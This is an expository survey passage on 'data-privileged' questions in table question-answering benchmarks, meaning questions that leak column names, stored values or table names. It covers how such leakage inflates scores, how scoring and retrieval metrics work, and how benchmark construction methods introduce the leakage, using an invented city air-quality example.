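# Data-Privileged Shortcuts in Question-Answering Benchmarks

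## What must a system do to answer a question from data it has not been shown?

Question answering over tables means answering questions in ordinary language from data in rows and columns, such as spreadsheets, company databases and files on a government's open-data site. Researchers measure progress with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with recorded correct answers. In many of these benchmarks, the questions contain words that only someone with access to the data could have known, such as a column name, the exact form of an entry or a file name. Gomm, Wolff and Hulsebos (2025) call such questions data-privileged in *Are We Asking the Right Questions?* These questions leave a system less to do, so its score may overstate how useful it would be to a person who has never seen the data.

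### Tables, schemas and queries

A table has a header, which lists the column names, and rows of cells beneath it. Usually a row describes one thing and each cell holds one fact about that thing. Pasupat and Liang (2015), in *Compositional Semantic Parsing on Semi-Structured Tables*, used an extract from a table of Summer Olympics to introduce WikiTableQuestions, a benchmark of 22,033 questions about 2,108 Wikipedia tables. With its columns in a different order, the extract is:

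| Country | City | Year | Nations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greece | Athens | 1896 | 14 |
| France | Paris | 1900 | 24 |
| USA | St. Louis | 1904 | 12 |
| … | … | … | … |
| Greece | Athens | 2004 | 201 |
| China | Beijing | 2008 | 204 |
| UK | London | 2012 | 204 |

The schema of this table is its four column names. A database usually has several tables, and its schema also includes the tables' names and the links between them, such as a customer number that appears in both a list of customers and a list of orders. The entries in the cells, such as Athens or 204, are stored values. Real databases are often harder to read than this table. *Spider* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2018), the paper behind a widely used database benchmark, mentions `stu_id` as a possible name for a column of student numbers. *Can LLM Already Serve as A Database Interface?* (Li, Hui and colleagues, 2023), which introduced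 the benchmark BIRD, describes a basketball database where a player at centre has the value C in a column called `pos`.

Anyone looking at the Olympics table can see when Greece last held the Games. With a million rows, the usual tool is SQL, the standard database language. If the table bears the name `summer_olympics`, the query is:

```
SELECT MAX(Year)
FROM summer_olympics
WHERE Country = 'Greece'
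```

The FROM line picks the table, the WHERE line keeps the rows with Greece in the Country column, and the SELECT line takes the largest year among them, which is 2004. The person or machine writing the query has to know the exact names and spellings. The query fails if it uses `Host` instead of `Country`, and it matches no rows if it uses 'Hellas' instead of 'Greece'.

To turn the table into a benchmark item, Pasupat and Liang pair it with the question "Greece held its last Summer Olympics in which year?" and record 2004 as the correct answer, or gold answer. (They kept an answer in the benchmark only if at least two crowd workers agreed on it.) The item also needs a scoring rule, which here requires the system's answer to match the gold answer. *Open Tabular Insight Extraction* (Gomm, de Rijke and Hulsebos, 2026), a review of systems and benchmarks in this area, represents a benchmark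 as a pair (T, E), where T is a collection of tables and E is a set of items. Each item combines an input with a function that scores the system's work between 0 and 1. In principle that function could judge the whole analysis, but in most current benchmarks it only compares the final output with a single reference.

### Open and closed settings

In WikiTableQuestions, the system receives the right table along with the question. This is a closed setting, in which the benchmark's makers have fixed the relevant table or database in advance and the asker, the system or both have been told which it is. In an open setting, the asker does not know what data exists, where it is or how it is structured, and the system has to find it. Herzig, Müller and colleagues (2021) describe *Open Domain Question Answering over Tables via Dense Retrieval* as the first study of the open setting for tables. They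 observe that the closed assumption simplifies the model but does not fit web search or virtual assistants, where no table comes with the question.

*TACO* (Deng, Fan and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for the open setting, contrasts questions about an agreed database with questions asked without one in mind. "Find the name of the employee with the highest salary" is a reasonable request when everyone involved has already settled on an employee database. Somebody who asks a city's open-data portal which libraries around Brooklyn have a copy of *One Hundred Years of Solitude* has no particular database in mind, and the answer may need both a database of public places and one of education and culture.

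In their 2026 review, Gomm and colleagues count even a large collection on a single subject as open, provided the asker does not know its contents. But what the asker knows is separate from what the system receives. A benchmark can look open because the system must search thousands of tables, even though its questions were written by someone reading the table containing the answer.

### An invented example, step by step

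The following example is invented, and so are all the names in it. A city holds 4,000 tables from its various departments. (The number is modest: the public part of TACO has 13,004.) A resident wants to know where the air was worst last winter, and asks:

> Which borough had the highest average nitrogen dioxide level in January 2026?

The sensor readings for that month are in a table called `aq_sensor_hourly_2026_01`, with one row per sensor per hour. The column `borough_cd` holds a code for the borough, and `no2_ugm3` holds the reading in micrograms per cubic metre. Someone who had this table open might ask instead:

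> In aq_sensor_hourly_2026_01, which borough_cd has the highest mean no2_ugm3?

With the plain wording, the system must first interpret the request. "Average" most likely means the arithmetic mean, and "January 2026" the whole month. Much of this follows from convention, as does the assumption that a question about the average income in Paris concerns Paris, France. But Gomm and colleagues, who use the Paris example in their 2026 review, add that the asker could still mean the city proper, the metropolitan area or the Île-de-France region. The pollution question is similarly ambiguous, because the mean could be taken over all readings in a borough or over the sensors' own means, which would give a sensor with many missing hours the same weight as the others.

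The system must next search 4,000 tables. Running a full question-answering model over every table would take too much computation, so Herzig and colleagues split the work between a fast retriever and a slower reader. The retriever turns the question and each table into vectors and picks the ten tables whose vectors best match the question's. The reader then looks for the answer in those ten. Many later systems divide the work the same way. The resident's question is difficult because the phrase "nitrogen dioxide" occurs nowhere in the name or header of the right table and may well occur in several wrong ones, such as an annual summary for 2024 or a list of monitoring sites. The city may also have no readings for January. According to the same 2026 review, none of the retrieval methods it covers actively handles that case, and most would return some tables anyway.

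Once it has a table, the system must match the words of the question to columns and stored values, a step known as schema linking. *WikiTableQuestions* (Pasupat, 2016) gives an example from a runner's competition results, where "place" refers to a column called Position and "city" to one called Venue. In the pollution example, the system must match "borough" to `borough_cd`, and "nitrogen dioxide" to `no2_ugm3` rather than to a neighbouring column for total nitrogen oxides.

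What remains is closer to what people ordinarily mean by analysis. The system chooses a method, say a plain mean over all readings in each borough, and computes it:

```
SELECT borough_cd, AVG(no2_ugm3) AS mean_no2
FROM aq_sensor_hourly_2026_01
GROUP BY borough_cd
ORDER BY mean_no2 DESC
LIMIT 1
```

GROUP BY collects the rows for each borough so that AVG yields one mean per borough, and the last two lines put the highest mean on top and drop the rest. To report the result, the system then has to turn a code such as 07 into the name of a borough, probably with the help of another table, and it should ideally tell the resident what data the figure is based on. That explanation matters, as a very similar case in the 2026 review shows. A public-health officer wants to compare nitrogen dioxide across boroughs before setting traffic policy. Gomm and colleagues point out that a simple average per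 borough reflects where the sensors sit and not where people breathe the air, so a correct computation could still mislead the officer.

In practice, a system may discover while computing that the table stops on 20 January and have to search again. It may also need several tables. The officer's measurements have coordinates instead of borough codes, so the system must also find a table of borough boundaries. Deng and colleagues describe a user who asked Beijing's city data service about an auto repair shop they suspected of polluting. The correct SQL looks up companies in one department's business register and their emissions in another department's records, though the user named neither source.

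### Which steps fall away

The table below compares the two wordings in the open setting and also includes the plain wording in a closed setting where the system already has the right table.

| Step | Plain wording, open setting | Plain wording, closed setting | Privileged wording, open setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpret the need | Settle what "average" and "level" mean | Same, with the table as a guide | Mostly settled: the mean of one column |
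| Find the table | Search 4,000 tables | Nothing to do | Look up a name |
| Match words to columns and values | Work out which columns fit | Same | Copy the column names |
| Choose a method | Decide how to average | Same | "Mean" is given; how to weight sensors is not |
| Compute | Group, average, sort | Same | Same |
| Report | Turn the code into a name, add caveats | Same | The bare code will do |

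A closed setting removes the search and makes interpretation somewhat easier. Gomm and colleagues noted in 2025 that people who know which database they are dealing with can leave more unsaid, because the database supplies context. The privileged wording removes more of the work than a closed setting does. A benchmark could give a system the privileged question and 4,000 tables and count as open, yet the system would have less to do than if it had the plain question and the right table, because little is left beyond a grouping and a sort. This is an extreme case, with three leaked names in one sentence. A question that leaked only `no2_ugm3` would give away the column, but the system would still have to work out which of the city's tables has it. Leaked names also don't help with the officer's problem of whether a plain mean is the right thing to compute.

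Researchers study these steps under several names. In table question answering, the system usually receives a single table with the question. In text-to-SQL, where the system translates a question into SQL, it receives a database's schema and often its contents too. A data-analysis agent, a language model that writes and runs code over several rounds, receives one or more data files and an environment to run its code in.

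All of these are closed by default, and most existing work remains closed. Of the 58 systems in the 2026 review by Gomm and colleagues, 41 cannot retrieve tables. Of the 23 benchmarks the review compares in detail, 9 give the system exactly the tables it needs, and only 6 require a search. The other 8 offer a limited choice of tables, mostly within one database.

### How benchmarks keep score

Exact match is the most common scoring rule. An answer scores 1 if it equals the gold answer and 0 if it does not, often after a program has removed trivial differences such as a currency sign. This works well for short answers like 2004 but poorly for open-ended analysis. For *InfiAgent-DABench*, a benchmark of 257 questions about 52 data files, Hu, Zhao and colleagues (2024) therefore added constraints on the method and a fixed answer format to each question, so that only one answer could be right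 and a program could read it. In a pilot they had tried GPT-4 as a grader of free-form answers, and it agreed with human experts only 67% of the time. The drawback of the constraints is that the question now largely specifies the method, which the agent would otherwise have to choose.

In text-to-SQL, "exact match" often means comparing the SQL text itself. The survey *Reimagining Text-to-SQL* (2026) gives the example of two queries that differ only in the order of their conditions. They return the same result, but the system still scores 0. Exact-match scores for text-to-SQL and table question answering may therefore measure quite different things.

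Execution accuracy avoids this by running the system's query and the gold query on the same database and comparing what comes back. Li and colleagues define it over N questions as

EX = (1/N) · Σ 1(Vₙ, V̂ₙ)

where Vₙ is the result of the gold query for question n, V̂ₙ is the result of the system's query, and the term inside the sum is 1 when the two are identical and 0 otherwise.

Identical results do not prove that two queries mean the same thing. *Taming SQL Complexity* (2025) gives the example of a query that omits the condition "salary above 50,000" but still passes, because all the relevant employees in the test database earn more than that. A wrong query could pass by luck even more easily on the pollution question, because the answer is one borough out of perhaps five. A query that used the single highest reading instead of the mean could easily return the same borough. A strict comparison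 can also reject a correct query. If the gold query returns only the borough code, the SQL above would fail because it also returns the mean.

Neither rule shows which step went wrong. For the search step, researchers use top-k retrieval accuracy, or recall at k, which is the share of questions for which the gold table is among the k tables that the system ranks highest. In 2021, Herzig and colleagues measured it on 966 questions from real Google searches, with 169,898 Wikipedia tables to search. BM25, a standard method that scores tables by the words they share with the question, ranked the gold table first for 16.8% of the questions and in the top ten for 40.1%. Their best trained retriever reached 42.4% and 81.1%. BM25's top-ten score was slightly lower than the trained retriever's top-one score, so a retrieval score means little unless k is reported. The measure also counts every table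 except the gold one as a miss, even if another table holds the same answer. Herzig and colleagues reduced that problem by merging near-identical tables beforehand.

Their full system, retriever and reader together, got 37.7% of the answers exactly right. They also analyzed errors on a separate set of development questions. For 12% of these questions, none of the ten retrieved tables contained the answer, and for 34% the reader failed to extract the correct text.

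## What makes a question data-privileged?

Gomm and colleagues call a question data-privileged when it uses knowledge that a person in the open setting could not have. A question is data-independent if somebody could ask it without knowing the structure or contents of any particular dataset. The two versions of the pollution question are easy to sort by this definition, but many benchmark questions are harder because sorting them requires some idea of what askers know and how much of it they state.

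### What the asker knows and leaves unsaid

The 2025 paper starts from the asker's mental model, their working idea of the system and the data behind it. This idea is usually incomplete, and it shapes how they word the question. The resident in the pollution example probably imagines some kind of air measurements, perhaps by neighbourhood and day. An analyst who loads the sensor readings every month knows the actual columns. Both may want the same number, but only the analyst can ask for it by column name.

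People also leave things out of their questions, which Gomm and colleagues explain with the work of the philosopher Paul Grice. Grice held that people in a conversation normally cooperate, and he drew up maxims that a cooperative speaker follows. His maxim of quantity, as set out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paul Grice* (2005), is to say as much as the exchange requires and no more. Someone who asks "What is the average summer temperature in Copenhagen?" doesn't define summer, list the years or specify an arithmetic mean, because they expect the listener to understand the question without these details.

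The asker and the system therefore both help specify the question. The asker names the place, such as Copenhagen. Convention often supplies other details, so that "highest mountain" means the highest in the world. The asker may also deliberately leave some choices to the system. A request for the "relationship between" two quantities lets the system compute either a Pearson correlation, which measures how closely the points follow a straight line, or a Spearman correlation, which compares only their rank order. Gomm and colleagues call a question cooperative if it gives the system enough information to reach at least one valid combination of procedure and data. "What is the average temperature?" is not cooperative, because it names no place and no convention supplies one.

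Column names are acceptable in a question when the asker knows the database. If two colleagues share a database and one asks the other for the mean of `no2_ugm3`, the request is exactly as informative as it needs to be. In the open setting, the same wording is a problem because the asker has never seen the column name, so it cannot be part of their mental model. A benchmark that includes the name anyway shifts the work of finding the right column from the system to an asker who could not have done it. Gomm and colleagues therefore require realistic questions to be data-independent, in addition to requiring that a system can make sense of them.

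### Structural, value and container references

The paper distinguishes three forms of privileged wording, with detailed rules that let a language model sort the questions of existing benchmarks.

A structural reference names a column or another part of the schema. Some are obvious from the spelling, such as `first_name`, `SalePrice` or a request for the mean of the "EVENTTIME" column. Others combine ordinary English words in a way few people would, such as "satisfaction score composite", or "event message type" where a person would ask what kind of event happened. Words from data management, such as a record's "key" or "index", count too. A term qualifies if the asker more likely copied it from a header than thought of it independently.

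By that test, professional jargon does not count. "Earnings per share" may well be a column header, but people in finance use the phrase anyway. The exemption is sensible, though it means that an unprivileged wording can give a system just as much help as a privileged one. *TableSeek* (2026), which describes a system that looks for tables by trying out word patterns, includes a question about the dates of tests with an ANA level above 64 and an anti-cardiolipin IgM level above 11.5. ANA is the usual medical abbreviation for antinuclear antibodies, and it is also the exact name of the column. A doctor who has never seen the database would give the system an exact match just by talking shop. (The other term is less lucky, because its column is called `acligm`.)

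A ban on table and column names would be easier to enforce, but it would make the ANA question less realistic by removing a term that doctors use. *Finding the Right Tables and Columns* (2026) uses such a ban in its prompts for generating questions, which tell the model to describe what the fields mean instead.

A value reference uses a stored value that is not public knowledge, such as the order number #A729-T, or identifies a user by a stored detail, such as having ordered pizza for $102.07. Descriptions of a value's format also count, such as product codes that start with "SKU-" followed by eight digits. So do quotation marks around an ordinary word, as in "count visitors that are 'Adult'", because they suggest a lookup of an exact entry. Names of people, places and films don't count, and neither do dates, however specific.

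An exact value in a question helps more when the data is untidy. *Bootstrapping Semantic Layer from Execution for Text-to-SQL* (2026) describes hospital records in which a single drug or disease appears under trade names, generic names, Korean translations, hospital codes and clinical abbreviations. If a question already contains the hospital's code, the system does not have to find out which of these forms the relevant column uses.

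Gomm and colleagues put some values in a middle class, which they call obscure. Their example is a question about the nationality of the sprinter who ran the 100 metres in 9.91 seconds at the 2009 World Championships. The time is on public record, but hardly anyone would identify a runner by it without the results table in front of them. Under a strict reading of the definition, this question would not count as privileged, because the definition covers only knowledge that the asker could not get. In their 2026 review, however, Gomm and colleagues count obscure values as privileged. That seems the better reading, because realism depends on how a person without the table would plausibly phrase the question, not on whether they could have looked up the number.

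A container reference mentions the table, file or dataset, as in "the country information table" or "Using the provided dataset, find the top five most frequent qualifications." A mention of a "column" or "field" counts as structural instead. The rules also cover loosely described sources such as "the UN survey", which is less convincing because people who have never opened a data file know that surveys and censuses exist. A resident could naturally ask about their district's results in the last census.

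A question's complexity doesn't indicate that it is data-privileged. The resident could ask which borough with more than 200,000 people had the highest average nitrogen dioxide on weekdays in January 2026, and each condition could come from the resident's own interests.

### Privileged and still unclear

It is tempting to think of a privileged question as an over-precise one. Many are precise, but privilege concerns where the words come from, and underspecification concerns whether the words settle on one reading. All four combinations exist:

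| | Sufficiently specified | Underspecified |
|---|---|---|
| **Data-independent** | Which countries joined the European Union after 2000? | How does construction waste compare? |
| **Data-privileged** | What was the mean SalePrice of homes sold in Ames, Iowa, in 2008? | What is the mean of the EVENTTIME column? |

The construction waste question comes from the 2026 review, where Gomm and colleagues point out that no convention specifies what to compare the waste with, by what measure or in which region. The house-price question is invented. It copies a column name but also states the place, year and calculation, so an analyst with access to every table in the world would know what to look for.

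The same analyst could do little with the EVENTTIME question. It gives the column's exact name, but many tables may have a column with that name, and the question doesn't identify the events or their dates. Container references often have the same problem. "Using the provided dataset" doesn't identify the subject or the period if the system has thousands of datasets and nobody has provided a particular one. The 2025 rules therefore treat such a phrase as both privileged and ambiguous about the scope of the data. Gomm and colleagues measure the two properties separately in both their papers.

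Fixing the database does not remove underspecification either. *Text-to-SQL Models Make Choices Without Saying So* (Xu, Lin and Ma, 2026) discusses a BIRD question that asks how many accounts in North Bohemia have made a transaction with a partner's bank "being AB". The gold query counts a row for every matching transaction and returns 2,260, but counting each account once returns 55. The bank name AB looks like an internal code, so the question is probably privileged as well, but the code does not help in deciding whether to count transactions or accounts.

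In practice, the two properties tend to occur together because a column name often settles what the asker means, so it is easy to remove both by accident. *ODUTQA-MDC* (2026), a benchmark for systems that ask clarifying questions, deliberately removes both by changing "green coverage ratio" to "how is the environment?" If a system then does worse, it may have failed to connect the question with the right column, or it may have had no way of knowing that "environment" meant greenery and not air or noise. "How much of the area is covered by greenery?" would be a fairer test of privilege alone, since it drops the technical term and keeps most of the meaning.

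### The wording effect

The harm that privileged wording does to a benchmark depends on how much it raises scores. The natural measure is the wording effect, which is the difference in score between a privileged and a data-independent wording of the same need, all else equal. With N pairs of questions, where pᵢ is the privileged wording and dᵢ the data-independent wording of need i, and s is the score between 0 and 1 that a system receives, it is

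W = (1/N) · Σ [s(pᵢ) − s(dᵢ)]

Suppose a system answers 150 of 200 privileged questions correctly and 110 of their data-independent partners. Then W is 0.75 − 0.55, or 20 percentage points. W can be calculated from execution accuracy, which covers everything from search to the final result, or from top-k retrieval accuracy, which covers only the search.

W depends on the questions, the system and the collection of tables. A system that is very good at matching everyday words to cryptic column names might score the same on both wordings, and so might any system that has only one table to choose from. The questions would still be privileged, but the privilege would not affect those scores.

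It is hard to hold all else equal when measuring the effect of wording. Xu and colleagues gave four current models held-out questions from BIRD, once as originally worded and once as an exact, program-generated description of the gold query in words. The models answered 49–74% of the original questions correctly and 96–100% of the exact descriptions. The gap shows how much wording can matter, but the exact descriptions specify the columns, the steps, every choice about how to calculate, and the form of the output, so the gap is not a wording effect in the sense above. Xu and colleagues treat it as an upper bound on the accuracy lost to wording. When they had a model assign causes to the failures, the common ones included phrases that the system had matched to another column or value, which bear on privilege, and a different set of output columns (such as a name instead of an ID), which has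 little to do with it.

The main experiment in the same paper is a better model for measuring W. For each test, Xu and colleagues wrote three requests that differ in only one choice. In one test, the first request is to calculate each film's daily rental price and then average those prices, the second is to divide the average price by the average rental period, and the third is simply for the "average rental price per day". Since nothing else changes, any difference in the answers must come from that choice or from chance. A test of privilege could likewise vary only the column name and keep the filters, calculation and requested output the same.

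Language models often change too much when they write such variants. In a trial on 60 tasks, direct generation kept the shared requirements intact in only 32 drafts. When the model wrote from a plan that listed what had to stay the same, the number rose to 52. Xu and colleagues also found that having a model rewrite an open request to include the user's choice lowered accuracy by 8.5 to 10.5 points, compared with leaving the request alone and adding a clause. The rewrites mostly kept the choice but omitted something else, such as a formula or an output column. If an experimenter has a model rewrite a question to remove the column names, accuracy could therefore drop by around ten points for reasons unrelated to privilege.

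### Why the help counts as a shortcut

Gomm and colleagues write that privileged questions provide "shortcuts". In machine learning, the word usually refers to something a model has learned. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines a shortcut as a decision rule that does well on test data resembling the training data and fails when conditions change. In the paper's toy example, a neural network is trained to tell stars from moons. In the training pictures, the stars are always at the top right or bottom left and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network learns the positions and ignores the shapes, so it does no better than chance once the positions change.

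Geirhos and colleagues use the term "shortcut opportunities" for features of the data that make a shortcut possible. The positions of the stars are one example, and privileged wording, such as a column name in a question, is another. The wording is part of the data, not a rule that a model had to learn. The corresponding rule is to pick the table or column that shares the most words with the question. A model may learn this rule in training, but BM25 has it built in and needs no training questions. In either case, the rule works well as long as the benchmark's questions repeat the headers, and it fails on a question like the resident's.

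The analogy is limited because the network that judged stars by their position was doing something nobody wanted, while a system that receives the name `no2_ugm3` and goes straight to that column is doing what any competent analyst would do. The mistake is to take the resulting score as evidence of how well the system would serve a person who doesn't know the name. Psychologists would call this a problem of construct validity, which *Measuring what Matters* (2025) defines as whether a test measures the phenomenon it is meant to measure.

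Several other flaws also inflate scores by letting a system reach the gold answer without doing the analysis. A model can recall the answer if the test questions and their answers were in its training data. If a question offers four options, a model may be able to guess from the options alone. An agent with access to a computer may find a file containing the answers. A privileged question normally still requires the system to do the computation. For example, if the numbers in a table changed after training, a model that had memorised the old answer would be wrong, but a system that had relied on a leaked column name would run its query and get the new answer right. The flaws can also combine, since the column names of a widely used public dataset may lead a model to draw on what it learned about that dataset in training.

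### Privileged for whom?

The definition depends on what the asker could know, which varies from one asker to another. A customer who placed order #A729-T has the number in a confirmation email and can ask about the order without having seen the shop's database. A library's call number, another of the paper's examples of a privileged value, is printed on the book's spine. In their 2026 review, Gomm and colleagues also allow the asker to be an automated agent acting on somebody's need. An agent that had just read the city's data catalogue could naturally use file names in its questions.

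The wording is also imperfect evidence of what the asker knew. An annotator with a table open can write a natural question, such as the one about Greece's last Summer Olympics, and a term can look like a column name without matching any column in the right table. The language model that applies the 2025 rules is given only the question, so it cannot check for a match. *TableSeek* reports a search in which the system tried patterns such as `businessentityid` and chose a decoy table with a column of that name, while the table it needed had `EntityBizID`. Schema-like words in a question could lead a system to the wrong table in the same way.

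Whether a question is data-privileged therefore depends on its wording, the asker and the data. Once the asker is fixed, as in the open setting, privilege becomes a property of the question. For a tool that serves the city's own air-quality analysts, `no2_ugm3` is everyday vocabulary, and a benchmark for that tool could use it freely. Spider and BIRD can likewise include their databases' vocabulary when used to test systems that work on a known database. Gomm and colleagues included both in their analysis because researchers also use such benchmarks to evaluate systems for the open setting.

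## How does knowledge of the data get into the question?

Benchmark makers usually pick a table or a document first and then produce a question that it can answer, whereas the resident who worries about the air starts with a question and then looks for data. Gomm and colleagues (2025) trace privileged wording to this practice of starting from the data. Annotators built the questions in DA-Code, a benchmark for data-science agents, around specific tables. The questions in InfiAgent-DABench are synthetic, and other benchmarks mix the two methods.

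An annotator may write the question while looking at the table, or a program may build it from a query or from a template with slots for column names. A language model may write questions from the schema. Researchers may also take a question written for a known table, add the context it lacked, and reuse it in an open setting.

### The first open evaluations

Question answering began in closed domains. In *Retrieving and Reading*, Zhu, Lei and colleagues (2021) start their history with Baseball, a 1961 system that answered questions about American baseball games, and LUNAR, a 1973 system that let geologists query chemical analyses of Moon rocks. They date open-domain question answering to 1999, when the Text REtrieval Conference (TREC), an evaluation series run by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), added a question-answering track. Systems had to search a collection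 of news articles and return the five snippets most likely to contain the answer.

According to NIST's *TREC-8 QA Data* (2002), the 200 test questions in that first round were written specifically for the track, and each question's creator also submitted an answer. Many of the questions could occur to anyone, such as what the capital of Uruguay is. But another asks who designed the shoe that "spawned millions of plastic imitations", known as jellies. Someone is unlikely to choose that wording without an article about the shoe in front of them. Researchers call turning a statement from a document into a question back-formulation. Such a question tends to contain the document's words, which helps any system that searches by shared words.

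For the next round, in 2000, NIST drew its questions from people who had actually wanted answers. NIST's *TREC-9 QA Data* lists two sources, a log of questions to Microsoft's Encarta encyclopedia and a log of queries to the search engine Excite. NIST's *QA Questions* notes that the Excite questions were created from the logged queries, so not all the wording was the users' own.

The best systems answered about 70% of the questions in the first round and about 65% in the second. Voorhees (2001), in *The TREC Question Answering Track*, nevertheless describes the second result as a very significant improvement, because real users' questions had made the task considerably harder. This is an informed judgement, but it does not measure the effect of wording, because the questions in the two rounds were about different things and the systems had changed in between. If the systems had improved as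 much as Voorhees thought, the five-point drop understates how much harder the questions had become.

The second round still depended on knowledge of the data in one respect, because NIST's assessors checked that the news articles contained an answer to each question. Encarta's users could not have known which of their questions a set of news articles would answer. The check did not change the wording of the questions, but it excluded questions that the data could not answer, which real users often ask.

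### Seeking information and probing a reader

The same contrast later appeared in text question answering on a much larger scale. For SQuAD (2016), crowd workers wrote questions about Wikipedia articles while looking at the text. For Natural Questions (2019), the makers took queries that people had typed into Google Search. They linked documents to the questions only after the questions were written, as *A Dataset of Information-Seeking Questions and Answers Anchored in Research Papers* (2021) points out.

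In *QA Dataset Explosion*, a survey of question-answering benchmarks, Rogers, Gardner and Augenstein (2021) consider the distinction between information-seeking and probing questions the most fundamental in the field. People ask information-seeking questions because they don't know the answer. They write probing questions, to which they already know the answer, to test a person or a machine. SQuAD's questions are probing, since, as Rogers and colleagues observe, someone who had a paragraph in front of them and wanted a fact from it would simply read it.

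The distinction concerns the writer's purpose, but privileged wording depends more on what the writer has seen. The 2021 paper on research papers defines information-seeking questions partly by access: the writer is interested in the answer or at least has no access to it. Writers can copy a table's column names only if they have seen them, whether they are curious analysts or bored crowd workers. A probing purpose also doesn't always show in the wording. SQuAD includes a question about which program at Notre Dame offers a Master of Education degree, and Rogers and colleagues note that a college applicant could ask the same thing.

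Search logs also have drawbacks. The survey cites an estimate that nearly half of the questions in Natural Questions are ambiguous. People also ask search engines fairly simple questions because they do not expect them to handle complex ones, so a log would contain few requests like the public-health officer's comparison of boroughs. The wording is somewhat selected too, since the makers of such benchmarks filter out fragments like "tallest mountain Scotland". Switching from SQuAD's method to that of Natural Questions therefore makes the wording less privileged, but it also produces more underspecified questions and ones that require less demanding analysis.

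### The argument from ecological validity

De Vries, Bahdanau and Manning (2020) generalize such concerns in *Towards Ecologically Valid Research on Language User Interfaces*. They borrow a term from psychology, where a study has ecological validity if its findings hold in naturally occurring situations. A language interface is supposed to help particular people with a particular task. If researchers collect questions from other people under other conditions, a better score may not mean a more useful interface.

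De Vries and colleagues' ideal procedure starts with a group of people who would benefit from the interface. They make their requests to a "wizard", a person who plays the part of the unfinished system and translates each request into, say, SQL. The researchers train a model on the recorded conversations, and people from the same group then judge how well it serves them. De Vries and colleagues list five common departures from this procedure: synthetic language, artificial tasks, question writers who are not prospective users, scripts that influence what users say, and interfaces that allow only one question.

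De Vries and colleagues give Spider as one example of a benchmark whose questions were written by the wrong people. Its writers were eleven computer science students who knew SQL. For each of 200 databases, they had to write 20 to 50 questions that covered a number of SQL patterns, and they did not want to learn anything from the data. De Vries and colleagues found that some of the questions read like literal translations of the SQL and sometimes refer to column names. One asks for the names of customers who bought product "food" at least once. Under the rules that Gomm and colleagues later drew up, the quotation marks alone would make this question privileged. However, a footnote in the 2020 paper cites other researchers' observation that questions in other database benchmarks rarely mention column names. Writers who can see the database therefore don't always copy from it, and the instruction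 to cover SQL patterns may be part of the reason it happened in Spider.

Wording can also pass from one benchmark to another. In CoSQL, users explored a database by chatting with a wizard, prompted by a question from Spider. One user, whose prompt was about the earliest date on which any claim was made, asked on which days the claims were made, then when the earliest claim was made, and later for its "claim ID". De Vries and colleagues found that users often stayed this close to the prompt, although they were told to explore.

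The paper's best evidence that the choice of askers matters comes from questions about images. For the VQA dataset, which was built partly with visually impaired users in mind, sighted crowd workers wrote questions meant to stump a "smart robot". VizWiz instead collected questions from blind people about photographs they had taken themselves. These questions were often conversational and sometimes incomplete, and 21% required reading text in the picture. VQA-type models struggled with them, but many of the photographs were also of poor quality, so the change of askers explains only part of the difficulty.

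Ecological validity is a broader standard than data-independence. One synthetic benchmark that the paper criticises asks whether a man's sibling married a certain woman, influenced three members of a film's crew and also influenced a fourth person. The question contains only public names, but hardly anyone would ask it. Natural Questions also falls short of ecological validity, because it allows each user only one question. De Vries and colleagues cite a study of conversations about a database, in which 36% of the questions depended on earlier ones.

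Even proponents of this argument think artificial tasks can help researchers develop new learning methods. They object mainly to incremental work on benchmarks whose relation to real use is unclear. Rogers and colleagues add that an advantage of probing questions is that a benchmark maker can aim them at kinds of reasoning that rarely occur in a log of real questions. For example, the questions people ask a city's data portal might include very few that require a statistical test.

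### Queries and templates

Benchmark makers can start with a query and derive the question from it, instead of asking a person to write a question about a table. Rogers and colleagues describe datasets over tables and knowledge bases whose makers used templates to turn logical queries into sentences, and sometimes edited the results by hand. A query has to use the schema's terms, and a literal conversion keeps them in the question. For example, the SQL for Greece's last Summer Olympics would become "What is the maximum Year where Country is Greece?" An editor would have to reword that into something a sports fan might say.

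A template can also have slots that take column names directly. Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Tabular Research via Continual Experience-Driven Execution*, used such templates for DTR-Bench, a benchmark of 500 analytical questions about spreadsheets. They defined eight personas, including an investor, a sales manager and a social researcher, and gave each one four templates. The investor's template for risk and return asks about the relationship between {NumericCol1}, which stands for returns, and {NumericCol2}, which stands for a measure of risk. One of the social researcher's templates reads:

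> Measure the distribution of {NumericCol} across {Category} using Gini coefficient and decile ratios.

The Gini coefficient measures inequality, from 0 when all shares are equal to nearly 1 when one party has everything. If the spreadsheet has columns called Revenue and Region, the finished question is for the Gini coefficient of the distribution of "Revenue" across "Region". A program can then compute the answer, which is about 0.342 in a sample from the paper.

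Dong and colleagues designed the templates to name specific columns in quotation marks, specify the method and request a structured output such as a ranking. As in InfiAgent-DABench, the question largely determines the method, though the calculations can still be long.

The makers also helped the system through their checks. They excluded columns with headers such as "Unnamed:" or bare numbers, used a template only if the table had columns of the right type, and skipped questions about trends when they could not detect a date column. These are sensible precautions against broken questions, but they also mean that the system never has to deal with a meaningless header or discover that the table cannot answer the question.

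Dong and colleagues present the personas as a way to make the questions reflect authentic data-science tasks. A persona affects a question's subject and statistics, since investors care about risk and social researchers about inequality. It does not affect what the asker knows about the spreadsheet. DTR-Bench supplies the table with the question, so the column names matter less there than they would in a test of search.

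### A schema in the prompt

A language model can write the questions instead of an annotator. Dong and colleagues combined their templates and table descriptions with DeepSeek-3.2, but a benchmark maker can also skip the templates and ask a model to write questions from the schema alone. The risk is that the model will copy names from the schema into its questions. Suppose a benchmark maker asks for ten questions with definite answers about the city's sensor readings, and the prompt contains the names `borough_cd` and `no2_ugm3`. Repeating those names is the safest way to produce a question that the table can answer, and the model has no experience of living in the city to draw on instead.

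The schema may determine what a model's questions are about, even when they contain no table or column names. *Finding the Right Tables and Columns* bans those names, relying on a good model's ability to work out that `no2_ugm3` means nitrogen dioxide and use the ordinary term. But because the table has one row per sensor per hour, the model might generate a question about which sensor had the highest reading at three in the morning. A resident would be more likely to ask whether the air near a school is safe. Rules that look for suspicious terms would probably let the sensor question pass because it contains no copied name.

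### Old questions in a new setting

Researchers who want to test search over many tables need thousands of questions, and the closed benchmarks already have them. *GTR*, a 2025 paper by Zou, Fu and colleagues, introduced MultiTableQA, which reuses tables and questions from four existing datasets, including WikiTableQuestions. The team kept about 20,000 tables and split them by rows or columns into 60,000 smaller ones, so that a system would have to combine several pieces to find an answer.

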